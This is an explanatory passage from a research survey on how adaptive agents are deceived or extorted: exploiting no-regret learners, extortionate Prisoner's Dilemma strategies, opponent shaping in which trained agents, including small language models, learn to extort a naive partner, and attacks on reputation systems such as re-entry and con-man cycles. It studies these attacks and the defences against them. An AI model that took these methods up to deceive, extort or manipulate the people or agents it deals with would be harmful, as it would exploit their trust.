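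The deceiver does not need to know which rule the learner uses. If it has a list of short-memory rules the learner might follow, it can prepare a lure for each and find the highest-scoring lure by trial and error. In a long game this also achieves about half the best total score, although the proof assumes that the deceiver can repeat a neutral move to clear the learner's memory. So the difficulty of computing the best deception mostly protects learners with long memories in complicated games, and a simple deception may still work on them.

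### Learning rules that limit the deceiver

A learner can do better with a different rule. Its regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by always taking the best single action. In the alternating game, the ERM learner lost about 51 points over 100 rounds and would have lost nothing by always sitting out, so its regret was about 51. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the other player does. Such rules are simple and widely used. One of them, the Multiplicative Weights algorithm, chooses actions at random but favours those with higher running totals.

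Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that this is enough to keep a deceiver from beating the benchmark in the long run if the game is zero-sum or the learner has only two actions. The alternating game is zero-sum apart from the tiny payoff for sitting out, so the deceiver's average payoff would fall from a half to roughly zero.

Ordinary no-regret learning can fail when interests partly coincide and the learner has three or more actions. Suppose the components buyer can pay in advance, pay in advance with insurance, or inspect the parts before accepting them. The supplier can ship good parts or cheat. The supplier earns less from shipping an insured order because the insurer requires certified packing. The supplier's payoff is listed first.

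| | Buyer pays in advance | Buyer insures | Buyer inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supplier ships** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −1 |
| **Supplier cheats** | 5, −4 | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |

If the supplier had to announce its policy, its best option would be to cheat on one order in five. The buyer would be only just willing to keep paying in advance, and the supplier's payoff would average 3.4.

Suppose instead that the supplier ships the first 100 orders and cheats on the next 100, and that the buyer always chooses the option with the highest running total. After the first 100 orders, the totals are 100 for paying in advance, 0 for insuring and −100 for inspecting. Another 25 orders, all betrayals, reduce the total for paying in advance to 0, and the buyer switches to insurance. Inspection is the right response to a cheat, but its total is still −75 and needs the remaining 75 orders to reach 0. The buyer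 therefore never inspects, and the supplier averages 4 per order.

The buyer has no regret by the ordinary measure, because no single option would have earned more than its total of 0 over all 200 orders. Swap regret is stricter. For each action the learner chose, it measures how much more the best alternative would have earned in the same rounds, then adds up these amounts. The supplier cheated on all 75 insured orders, so inspecting them would have earned the buyer 75 points more, which makes its swap regret 75.

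A no-swap-regret learner reduces the per-round average of this figure towards zero. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to build one from ordinary no-regret learners, in effect by keeping a separate record for each action. In this example, the record for insured orders would contain only cheating, so the buyer would soon start to inspect.

Deng and colleagues prove that no deceiver can beat the benchmark in the long run against such a learner. They group the rounds by the action the learner chose and calculate how often the deceiver made each move in each group. If swap regret is close to zero, the learner's action in each group must have been close to the best reply to the deceiver's mix of moves in that group. The deceiver could therefore have announced that mix and earned about the same. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves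 the converse, that if a learning rule does not keep swap regret low, then in some game a deceiver can beat the benchmark by an amount proportional to the number of rounds.

These guarantees hold in mixed-motive games, but they are weaker than they sound. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the deceiver's advantage can take a very long time to disappear, and that a guarantee of no swap regret is not enough in some games with private information or several stages. Trade between a buyer and a supplier usually has both. A guarantee about long-run averages also does little against a supplier that cheats once, on an order fifty times the usual size, and then closes its account.

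A learner can meet the no-regret benchmark and still do badly. Deng and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, the other player can always earn close to the Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner. In the simple payment game, a supplier does this by shipping slightly more than a third of the time, and it keeps nearly all the gains from trade. The supplier's behaviour never changes, so the buyer has no change to detect. This strategy resembles the extortion strategies in the next section.

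No-regret learners are also poor at cooperating. Regret is calculated as if the other player would have made the same moves whatever the learner did, so it ignores any later reward or retaliation. By this measure, defecting would have earned more in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the learner cooperated, so a no-regret learner ends up defecting almost all the time, even against tit-for-tat.

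### Risking only what the other side has given away

Poker researchers have looked for ways to profit from an opponent's mistakes without giving up the guarantee of equilibrium play. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011) concluded that no agent could depart from equilibrium to exploit an opponent and still guarantee the value of the game. Gambling only past winnings does not preserve the guarantee, because those winnings may be luck. They imagined an agent that is $50 ahead halfway through a 100-round zero-sum game with value zero, and that then risks at most $1 per round. Its winnings would cover any losses, but against an opponent that played an equilibrium strategy all along, the agent expects to break even in the first half and may expect to lose in the second.

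They disproved this themselves in 2015, as Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, recount. The solution was to count gifts, which are the opponent's mistakes valued at what they cost it on average, instead of winnings. The agent keeps a budget k, which starts at zero, and in one version of the method each round goes as follows:

1. The agent works out its best reply to its current opponent model.
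2. It calculates the exploitability of that reply, meaning how far below the value of the game it could fall, on average, against the worst possible opponent.
3. If the exploitability is no more than k, it plays the reply. Otherwise it plays an equilibrium strategy.
4. It then adjusts k by what the opponent's observed move gave away or gained on average, assuming that the opponent played as well as possible in every other respect.

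For example, an opponent in rock-paper-scissors, played for $1 a round, might occasionally forfeit by answering too late. Three forfeits put $3 in the agent's budget. If the agent also thinks that the opponent favours rock, it can risk $1 a round from this budget by playing paper. If this is a trap, the opponent can win three rounds with scissors, but that only recovers the $3 it forfeited, because the agent returns to random play once the budget is empty.

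This safety can be expensive. If the opponent never forfeits but always plays rock, random play against it still averages zero, so the opponent gives no gifts. The agent's budget stays empty, and it passes up the $1 it could win every round by playing paper.

The method also requires an exact equilibrium, which is infeasible to compute for large games. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, for example, has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Jeary and Turrini therefore let an agent start from an approximate equilibrium and guarantee only that strategy's worst-case payoff, which is lower than an exact equilibrium's. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) takes games small enough to solve and calculates the possible loss from each exploit exactly, without relying on the opponent model. This is useful against a deceiver because the deceiver corrupts that model.

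Many other systems for exploiting opponents have no such limit. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, describe existing approaches as often vulnerable to deceptive adversaries. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *L2E*, trained an agent to adapt to new opponents after three updates, partly by having it practise against opponents designed to be hard to exploit. In a small poker game, the agent did well against a player that always calls and roughly broke even against a near-equilibrium one. But each test opponent kept to one strategy, so the results do not show how the agent would perform if an opponent changed its play after the agent had adapted.

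To limit an agent's risk in mixed-motive games, *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (2021) proposes that the agent treat anything it earns above its guaranteed payoff as capital to invest in further cooperation. Two agents that both wait for a surplus before cooperating will never start, so the paper suggests that they could accept a small risk in the first round. Damer and Gini offer a more adjustable compromise for two-player general-sum games. Their agent sets one parameter for its confidence in a prediction and another for the loss it will tolerate if the prediction is wrong.

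The investment rule would have prevented the worst outcome for the components buyer. After twenty deliveries, the buyer is 40 points better off than if it had kept its money, but the $100,000 order puts 50 points at risk. Under the rule, the buyer would have refused the order or cut it to $80,000. If the supplier had then disappeared with the $80,000, the buyer would have been as well off as if it had never traded. When the supplier is honest, a buyer that cuts the order loses the profit on the other $20,000.

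The rule does much less to discourage the supplier. In a zero-sum game, a deceiver loses whatever it gives the agent as bait. Here the supplier profits from the small orders that build up the buyer's surplus, and it can then take the surplus as well. The rule also lets a buyer that always invests its whole surplus triple its order each time, because investing a surplus of S and receiving the goods adds another 2S. At that rate, only a supplier with a discount factor below one sixth would cheat immediately instead of waiting for the next order.

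## How adaptive agents extort one another

An agent can exploit an adaptive partner without hiding anything or changing its behaviour. It follows a fixed rule under which the partner always earns more by cooperating more, while the agent keeps most of the gains. A partner that learns only from its own payoffs will then learn to cooperate with an agent that often defects. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has many such rules. They call a strategy extortionate if it enforces

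(my payoff − P) = χ × (your payoff − P).

The payoffs here are long-run averages, P is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ (the Greek letter chi) is the extortion factor, which is greater than 1. With the textbook payoffs P is 1, so an extortioner with χ = 3 ends up three times as far above 1 as its partner does, whatever the partner tries. It needs to remember only the last round:

| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from what it just did | Extortioner's payoff above 1, minus three times the partner's |
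|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game, the extortioner switches from cooperation to defection about as often as it switches back, so the changes in that column average out to zero. Every entry in the last column is 26 times the one beside it, so the last column also averages zero, which is the extortionate relation. The partner's choices determine how often each row occurs, but they can't move either average away from zero.

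The partner's best reply is to cooperate every time. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4, so it averages about 3.73 and the partner about 1.91. As χ increases, the extortioner's best average rises towards 4.33, but the partner's falls towards 1, and the partner then has no reason to cooperate. At χ = 1 both players earn the same, and tit-for-tat is one such strategy.

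A partner can end up cooperating without understanding the extortioner's strategy. Press and Dyson simulated partners that made small changes to their own strategy whenever a change raised their score. Against an extortioner with χ = 5, every partner ended up cooperating fully, earning 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94, although Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens. A longer memory would not help the partner, because against an opponent that remembers one round, any strategy with a longer memory earns the same as some strategy that remembers only one.

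### Refusing to pay

A partner that realises the extortioner could change its strategy can instead defect until it gets a better deal. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. When χ = 3, refusing lowers the partner's score by 0.91 per round and the extortioner's by 2.73. If the extortioner gives in and cooperates fully, the partner gains 1.09 per round. Without discounting, refusing leaves the partner better off if the fair play that follows lasts at least five-sixths as long as the refusal. But if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, refusing only lowers both scores.

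People often give in to extortion. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs. When the games were long and the players knew they faced a computer, extortionate programs outscored generous ones, and more than half of the extortioners ended up averaging a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies can instead foster fairness and cooperation.

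Extortion works less well once it becomes common. In an online discussion, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak point out that two extortioners who meet both get nothing, because if each insists on, for example, three times the other's surplus, only a surplus of zero satisfies both. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* likewise describes extortionate strategies as unstable in evolving populations. An extortionate AI agent would therefore do best where most of its partners adapt and few of them extort.

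Press suggests in the same discussion that players could also use the mathematics to make a treaty. Each player can choose a strategy that fixes the other's average score anywhere between 1 and 3, but neither can fix its own. Two players who understand this could agree to set each other's average at 3. A player that broke the agreement would not raise its own score, and the other player could lower that score as a penalty.

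### Shaping how a partner learns

Press and Dyson worked out their strategies by algebra. Researchers in opponent shaping instead train agents to find such strategies by accounting for how their own behaviour affects what a partner learns. A naive learner ignores this effect. It treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to raise its own payoff. Two naive learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma usually end up defecting.

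Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the method known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected total payoffs. A naive learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent changes θ₁ to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the step that a naive partner would take next to raise its own payoff. That step depends on θ₁, because the partner learns from what the agent does to it. The LOLA agent differentiates through the step, which means that it calculates how a small change in its own policy would alter the partner's next lesson. If answering defection with defection would teach the partner to cooperate, the calculation counts that as a benefit.

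Foerster and colleagues used a version of the prisoner's dilemma that pays each player −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Two naive learners averaged −1.98, whereas two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the learner −1.54. The learner did worse than the LOLA agent but better than it would have against another naive learner.

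An agent that anticipated LOLA's own learning steps gained nothing over LOLA, and both did slightly worse. Foerster and colleagues took this as a first sign that LOLA was hard to exploit, but they tested only opponents that also learned by small local improvements. They left open whether an adversary that searched more widely could do better.

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, built such an adversary, called M-FOS. It treats each whole episode of the game as a single move in a larger game, in which the partner updates its policy between moves. By trial and error, M-FOS learns which policy to play next so as to earn the most over a hundred of these updates. It doesn't need to know the partner's learning rule, though in the Prisoner's Dilemma it could see the partner's current policy. The table shows each agent's average payoff per round:

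| | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.98 | −1.52 | −2.14 |
| **LOLA** | −1.30 | −1.09 | −2.09 |
| **M-FOS** | −0.51 | −0.73 | −1.01 |

M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the naive learner is cooperating, then alternates between an extortionate policy and outright defection. The learner ends up with less than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. An extortionate strategy alone can't push a partner that replies optimally below that payoff. M-FOS succeeds because the learner adjusts only gradually, so it is still cooperating when M-FOS starts to defect.

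Partners that learn faster can still be extorted. Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against a partner that saw M-FOS's next policy in advance and calculated a nearly optimal reply. M-FOS learned an approximately extortionate strategy and averaged −0.71, still better than it would have scored under mutual cooperation.

The result against LOLA is less secure. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways and reported the better score for each pairing. M-FOS exploited LOLA only when trained with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the most successful of many candidates. When M-FOS was trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, both agents averaged about −1, as if they were cooperating.

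Language models can also extort each other. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with two billion parameters, to play the Prisoner's Dilemma in episodes of 20 rounds. One copy was a naive learner that updated after every episode. The other, the shaper, saw running counts of past outcomes and updated only after five episodes, so its reward depended on how the first copy changed during that time. Two naive learners playing each other earned 1.00 each per round, but the shaper earned 3.96 and its partner 0.10.

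The shaper cooperated often at first, then much less. It held that lower rate for a while to keep its partner cooperating, then cut back further. If the partner started out uncooperative, the shaper had to cooperate for longer before exploiting it. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play did not have the same effect.

Shaping can also benefit the partner. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that it gained most from mutual cooperation, the naive learner's average payoff rose from 1.00 to 2.86. All these agents chose between two fixed words and could not negotiate. The danger also depends on whether the victim keeps training on its own encounters, as a purchasing agent might if its owner regularly retrained it on past deals.

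### When two shapers meet

A shaper that assumes its partner is naive can do badly when the partner is a shaper too. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA agents "arrogant" because they expect to shape others without having to adapt to being shaped. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) blames LOLA's failures on agents pressing ahead because they expect their opponent to respond. Lu and colleagues report an example from the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve they get 0, and if they crash they get −100. Two LOLA agents averaged −86, because each kept going straight to make the other swerve.

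Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, worked out when shapers end up cooperating instead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their shapers learned to extort naive learners, even if they started out always defecting. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, both became cooperative. The payoffs for χ = 3 suggest why. Two extortioners with fixed strategies earn 1 each, but either could earn up to 1.91 by cooperating with the other, so if both are still learning, both have a reason to cooperate more.

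This works only if the agents first learn to extort. Groups of only shapers never stopped defecting against each other, while groups that mixed shapers with naive learners reached cooperation. According to Meulemans and colleagues, shapers need to see others learn before they can discover that their own behaviour can teach a partner to cooperate. Playing against other shapers, which are harder to exploit, then pushes them from extortion towards fairness.

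The same account explains LOLA's mixed record. When a LOLA agent looks only a few learning steps ahead, the partner it predicts still resembles the LOLA agent it actually faces, and the two cooperate. When it looks many steps ahead, it predicts a partner that has learned to give in, so both agents demand too much and do badly.

Later methods build reciprocity into the learning rule more directly. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses one of these, Advantage Alignment, which was developed by Duque and colleagues and works with more than two agents. Advantage Alignment makes an agent more likely to choose actions that help the others if recent play has gone well for that agent, and less likely if it has gone badly.

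### Cooperation from training on varied partners

Many current AI systems adapt during an interaction by using what has happened so far as context, without changing their parameters. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether this adaptation is enough to produce the same shift from extortion to cooperation without a special shaping method.

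One study trained small neural networks on Prisoner's Dilemma games of 100 rounds. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 point and mutual defection gave 0, while a lone defector got 2 and its victim lost 1. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against simple fixed players. Each fixed player was defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The networks weren't told which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer it from the partner's moves. They learned to cooperate with each other across ten runs, with either of two training methods.

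To find out why, Weis and colleagues separated the process into steps:

1. They trained a network only against the random fixed players. It learned to identify its partner's strategy during a game and to switch to the best reply.
2. They froze that network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort the frozen one, using its readiness to adapt to push it into unfair cooperation.
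3. They took two extortioners produced in this way and trained them against each other. Each drew more cooperation from the other during a game, and training then reinforced the change.

Cooperation depended on both a variety of training partners and the need to identify them. Networks trained only against other learning networks ended up defecting, and so did networks that Weis and colleagues told at the start whom they were facing. A network that already knows its partner has no need to adapt during the game, and extortion only works on a partner that adapts.

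The third step was more reliable with the main training method, in which a network learns to predict how the game will continue and favours moves that lead to better predicted outcomes. Extortioners trained this way moved steadily towards cooperation. With a more standard method, pairs of extortioners first moved towards cooperation, but some later collapsed into mutual defection.

These results do not show whether the cooperation would survive a partner from outside the training population, because the cooperating networks faced only the kinds of partner they had trained with. One could test this by freezing one of these networks and training a new agent to earn as much as possible from it. The second step did this to a network trained only on fixed players, and the new agent extorted it. Networks from the mixed population have also practised against learning partners, which might protect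 them. But they still have to adapt to their partners during a game, which is the weakness the extortioner used. LOLA agents also cooperated with each other, but agents trained with M-FOS later learned to exploit them. Agents that cooperate within one company's training population may therefore still be exploited by another company's agents.

### Reasoning one level deeper

M-FOS did better than LOLA partly because it accounted for how its partner was learning, whereas LOLA treated every partner as naive. Agents can also differ in how deeply they reason about each other's beliefs. An agent might model what its partner will do, while the partner models how the agent forms that expectation. The partner, which reasons more deeply, can then choose its actions to influence what the agent concludes.

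Suppose the components buyer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a supplier is honest. It assumes that a dishonest supplier fails to deliver half the time, and it will place a large order once it is 90% sure. The odds that the supplier is honest start at 1 to 9 and double with each delivery, so the buyer is about 88% sure after six deliveries and about 93% sure after seven. A supplier that knows how the buyer reasons can make exactly seven deliveries, then take payment for the large order without delivering it. The buyer calculates correctly, but its model omits the possibility that a supplier delivers because it knows what the buyer will conclude.

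An agent can mislead an extortioner in the same way. A player that would settle for a payoff of 1.91 can refuse it anyway, so that the extortioner thinks it will never give in and offers a fairer split. An extortioner that expects this bluff will hold out for longer, and a partner that expects the extortioner to hold out may not bother to bluff. Either agent can be deceived if it stops reasoning one step too early.

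Deeper reasoning does not always help, though. The more sophisticated version of LOLA gained nothing against ordinary LOLA. An extortioner that has fixed its strategy and now ignores its partner's behaviour can't be bluffed, however well its partner understands it. A shallower reasoner can also partly protect itself by watching for behaviour that is very unlikely under its model, which is one way to detect defectors.

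### Teaching a selfish learner to cooperate

An agent can also protect itself by making cooperation the most profitable policy for any partner that learns, without demanding an unfair share. Tit-for-tat does this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but most real tasks have no moves labelled "cooperate" and "defect". Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, extended the idea to such tasks with a method called approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT. It works as follows:

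1. Before the game, the agent trains two policies by playing against copies of itself. The cooperative policy maximises the two players' combined score, and in the selfish policy each player maximises its own.
2. During the game, the agent starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever its partner departs from that policy, the agent simulates how much the partner gained by doing so and adds this to a running total.
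3. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays the selfish policy for just enough turns to cost the partner more than it gained.
4. The agent then returns to cooperation.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in Coins, a game where two players collect coins of two colours on a grid. A player gets one point for taking any coin, but taking one of the other player's colour makes the other player lose two points. In the table, the second column gives the average score of two agents using the same strategy. The third shows how much worse the strategy does than a defector when its partner defects. The last shows how much a partner gains by always cooperating instead of always defecting.

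| Strategy | Score with its own kind | Safety against a defector | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Only amTFT made cooperation worthwhile for the partner. Grim trigger did no better than constant defection because it treats any unexpected move as a betrayal, and two cooperative players may take different routes to the same coin. amTFT tolerates such harmless differences because it measures what the partner gained instead of comparing the partner's moves with the moves it expected. It still loses something to a fixed defector, which can exploit it again each time it returns to cooperation.

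Lerer and Peysakhovich then fixed one player's strategy and trained a new, selfish learner against it, a test missing from the work on varied partners. Learners paired with an unconditional cooperator or a defector learned to grab every coin. Those paired with amTFT learned to cooperate, and both players scored more. The experiment covered one game and one kind of learner. An attempt to repeat it in a modified Pong failed because training was unstable.

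To use amTFT, an agent must see its partner's actions and estimate what the partner gains from them. It also needs a standard of cooperation that suits both sides, which is harder to choose when they differ in what they contribute or need. In Coins, the agent could simulate the game and knew how each player scored. A components buyer would have to estimate the supplier's costs and notice any secret cuts in quality, since a betrayal it can't see adds nothing to the running total.

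The punishment also has to come in time to matter. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that even a partner who knows everything about the agent does best by cooperating, but only if future cooperation is worth enough compared with the most the partner could gain from a single betrayal. The $100,000 order narrowly fails that condition, because the supplier gains 100 points from the theft and loses only 98 points of later trade. The buyer also cannot punish a supplier that has closed its account.

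## How defectors defeat reputation scores

The components buyer cannot punish a supplier that has closed its account, but it can warn other buyers. Online markets collect such reports and feed them into a trust model, a rule that converts a record of an agent's past conduct into a score for its reliability.

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple trust model that later ones build on. A seller's score is

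(good + 1) / (good + bad + 2),

where good and bad are the numbers of good and bad deals that buyers have reported. A new seller scores 0.5, and a seller with seven good deals and one bad one scores 0.8. The formula comes from the beta distribution, which statisticians use to estimate an unknown probability from a count of successes and failures. It is accurate if each deal turns out well or badly at random, with a probability that never changes. A concealed defector breaks that assumption, because it chooses which deals go badly.

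A seller with 980 good deals and 20 bad ones scores 981/1,002, or about 0.98. If each good deal was a $2,000 order and each bad one was a $100,000 order, the seller has stolen just over half the money it received. The components supplier had a score of 0.95 after its twenty deliveries, and a report of the $100,000 theft would lower it only to 0.91.

Jøsang and Ismail allow for this by weighting each report by the value of the deal. If the theft counts fifty times as much as a small order, the supplier's score falls to 0.29. But the weighting makes no difference until the theft has happened, because all twenty earlier orders were small and genuine. Their system can also reduce the weight of old reports so that the score responds faster when a seller's behaviour changes, but this helps defectors too. If each new report cuts the weight of earlier ones by a tenth, a bad report has only 12% of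 its original weight after twenty more deals.

Defectors can exploit reputation scores. In one case, three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned partly through honest sales and partly by rating each other. The buyer became suspicious and backed out just before paying.

### Attacks on five trust systems

Researchers often test trust models against sellers that cheat at random. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, instead simulated sellers that cheat strategically. Their market had 100 buyers and three groups of 250 sellers. One group was honest, one cheated on half its sales at random, and one used the attack being tested. Buyers paid in advance and learned 14 days later whether the seller had cheated them. To give the trust systems the best chance, all buyers reported truthfully, and every buyer received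 all the reports if the system used them.

Kerr and Cohen ran each attack against five systems:

- **Tran and Cohen:** each buyer learns only from its own purchases.
- **Beta:** buyers pool their reports and use the formula above.
- **TRAVOS:** buyers use the same formula, but rely on their own experience once they have enough of it. Until then they also use other buyers' reports, giving less weight to reporters that have not yet proved accurate.
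- **Yu and Singh:** buyers also put their own experience first, and keep track of how much they don't know about a seller.
- **Basic Trunits:** sellers earn units of trust and must put some of them up as a deposit for each sale.

All sellers charged the same prices, with a profit margin of 25%. An honest seller therefore made $25 on a $100 sale, while a cheat that shipped nothing made $100. A seller that always cheated needed only a quarter of an honest seller's sales to make the same profit.

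In the reputation lag attack, a seller was honest for 45 days, cheated for 15 days while the bad reports were still on their way, then dropped its accounts and opened new ones. In the value imbalance attack, a seller was honest on small sales and cheated on large ones, making enough honest sales to protect its score. In the re-entry attack, a seller cheated from the start and changed accounts whenever its record went bad. Sellers could also open many accounts at once and offer the same goods through all of them, which Kerr and Cohen call proliferation. In the combined attack, each seller used separate accounts to run all of these attacks except proliferation at the same time.

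The table shows the average cheating seller's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's, over the second half of a 1,000-day simulation. Values above 100 mean that cheating was more profitable than honesty.

| Attack | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cheating | 122 | 63 | 58 | 82 | 0 |
| Reputation lag | 139 | 59 | 74 | 270 | 101 |
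| Value imbalance | 146 | 126 | 225 | 200 | 35 |
| Re-entry | 5,573 | 229 | 310 | 263 | 292 |
| Proliferation | 332 | 307 | 318 | 492 | 521 |
| Combined | 6,765 | 288 | 613 | 723 | 578 |

Most of the systems made random cheating unprofitable. The reputation lag attack also failed against Beta and TRAVOS. It worked the first time, but when the cheats came back under new names, buyers apparently knew enough reliable sellers and preferred them to strangers. The value imbalance attack failed only against Trunits.

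TRAVOS did much worse than Beta against value imbalance, although the two use the same formula. A TRAVOS buyer that has had several good deals with a seller ignores other buyers' reports, so it doesn't react until it is cheated itself. TRAVOS buyers also discount reports in case the reporters are lying. Every report in this market was true, so the discounting only slowed them down.

Re-entry beat every system. A seller that never intends to deliver can advertise every product in the market, including ones it cannot make. This earns it more sales and keeps buyers from finding honest sellers. If ten unfamiliar accounts offer the same product, and nine belong to a cheat and one to an honest seller, the buyer has a 90% chance of picking the cheat. The buyer then learns only that one of the nine accounts is bad, and the cheat can replace that account. Proliferation works the same way but requires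 no cheating. The sellers that used it delivered every order and took most of the honest sellers' business.

The combined attack shows that a defector does not need to know which trust system it faces. It can try several attacks at once, because keeping an account with a bad score does it no harm. The attacks that work against that system bring in sales, and the other accounts go unused.

Kerr and Cohen describe another weakness, called exit, in which a seller cheats just before leaving for good. They did not test it separately, but they consider it extremely difficult to prevent. The components supplier combined exit with value imbalance.

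The percentages depend heavily on the simulated market. Two-thirds of the sellers were cheats of some kind, which made honest sellers unusually hard to find. The two very large figures for Tran and Cohen's system partly reflect a market with 1,000 products and a changing population, where buyers rarely met the same seller often enough to learn about it. Each figure also comes from a single run, although Kerr and Cohen say that results hardly varied between runs. They chose the attacks' settings arbitrarily, so a real defector might do better by tuning them.

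### Betraying the same partner again and again

A defector can keep cheating from the same account if its partners forgive it. *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems* (Salehi-Abari and White, 2009) studies a con-man that cooperates θ times, defects once, and repeats the cycle. The paper's example is an eBay seller who ships 980 good microphones and 20 faulty ones every month and keeps a high rating.

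Salehi-Abari and White tested the con-man on several trust models, including an early one by Yu and Singh in which trust starts at 0 and can range from −1 to 1. The test of this model used a gain rate of 0.05, so each cooperation by a trusted partner closes 5% of the gap between its current trust and full trust. The loss rate was 0.5, so a defection by a highly trusted partner doubles the gap. Trust is therefore lost faster than it is gained, but in simulations of 400 interactions with θ set to 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40, every con-man with θ above 10 still ended up trusted.

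The exact threshold is slightly higher. In *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* (2010), Salehi-Abari and White prove that making up for one defection takes

θ = ln(1 − loss rate) / ln(1 − gain rate)

cooperations, which is 13.5 with these rates. A con-man that cooperates 20 times per cycle more than repairs the damage. Its gap from full trust shrinks by about 28% with every cycle, so its trust approaches 1 and each new betrayal costs it less than the last.

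Beta scores have the same weakness, and the con-man doesn't need to know any of the model's settings to exploit it. Cooperating four times for each defection is enough to hold a score of 0.8 forever, and cooperating 19 times is enough to hold 0.95. TRAVOS uses the same formula for a buyer's own experience, so the result applies there too.

Salehi-Abari and White's repair is to make the rates depend on the partner's history. Each defection lowers the gain rate, so that trust is slower to return, and raises the loss rate, so that the next defection does more damage. In the version they analysed in 2010, the new gain rate is the old one times (1 − loss rate), and the loss rate moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1. If that fraction is a tenth, the con-man faces the following:

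| | Gain rate | Loss rate | Cooperations needed to regain trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the repair | 0.050 | 0.500 | 14 |
| After the first defection | 0.025 | 0.550 | 32 |
| After the second | 0.011 | 0.595 | 80 |
| After the third | 0.005 | 0.636 | 221 |

They prove that the number keeps rising with every cycle, so no fixed value of θ works forever. A partner can still earn forgiveness, but must cooperate for longer each time. This also penalizes honest agents that sometimes fail by accident. A supplier whose courier loses one parcel in twenty produces the same record as a con-man with θ = 19, and the loss rate never falls.

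The repair also does not prevent the first betrayal. Salehi-Abari and White say they do not try to identify a con-man before the first con, because it is hard to know what a cooperative partner intends. Their rule would not have affected the components supplier, which defected once and disappeared. A con-man can also return to the original rates by opening a new account after each betrayal.

### Deposits of earned trust

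Trunits, described in Kerr and Cohen's *Towards Provably Secure Trust and Reputation Systems in E-Marketplaces* (2007), is the one system that withstood value imbalance. It limits how much a seller can steal instead of predicting whether it will steal. Before each sale, the seller must give the market operator trust units, or trunits, in proportion to the price. If the buyer is satisfied, the seller gets them back with a small premium. If not, the seller loses them. The same trunits can't secure two sales at once, so a seller also can't exploit the delay before bad reports arrive by taking many orders together.

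Suppose each trunit covers $1,000, the premium is 10%, and the components supplier starts with two trunits. Twenty deliveries of $2,000 would bring its balance to six, so the largest order it could accept would be $6,000. To qualify for the $100,000 order, it would need another $940,000 of honest sales. The market therefore enforces a form of starting small, and even an impatient buyer cannot place a large order before the supplier has earned enough trunits.

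Kerr and Cohen prove that a rational seller under Trunits never cheats while it can go on trading. A seller that cheats on an order forfeits trunits that it could have used to cheat on an equally large order later. If it fills the order honestly, it keeps that option and also collects an honest profit and the premium now. The same argument applies to every later order.

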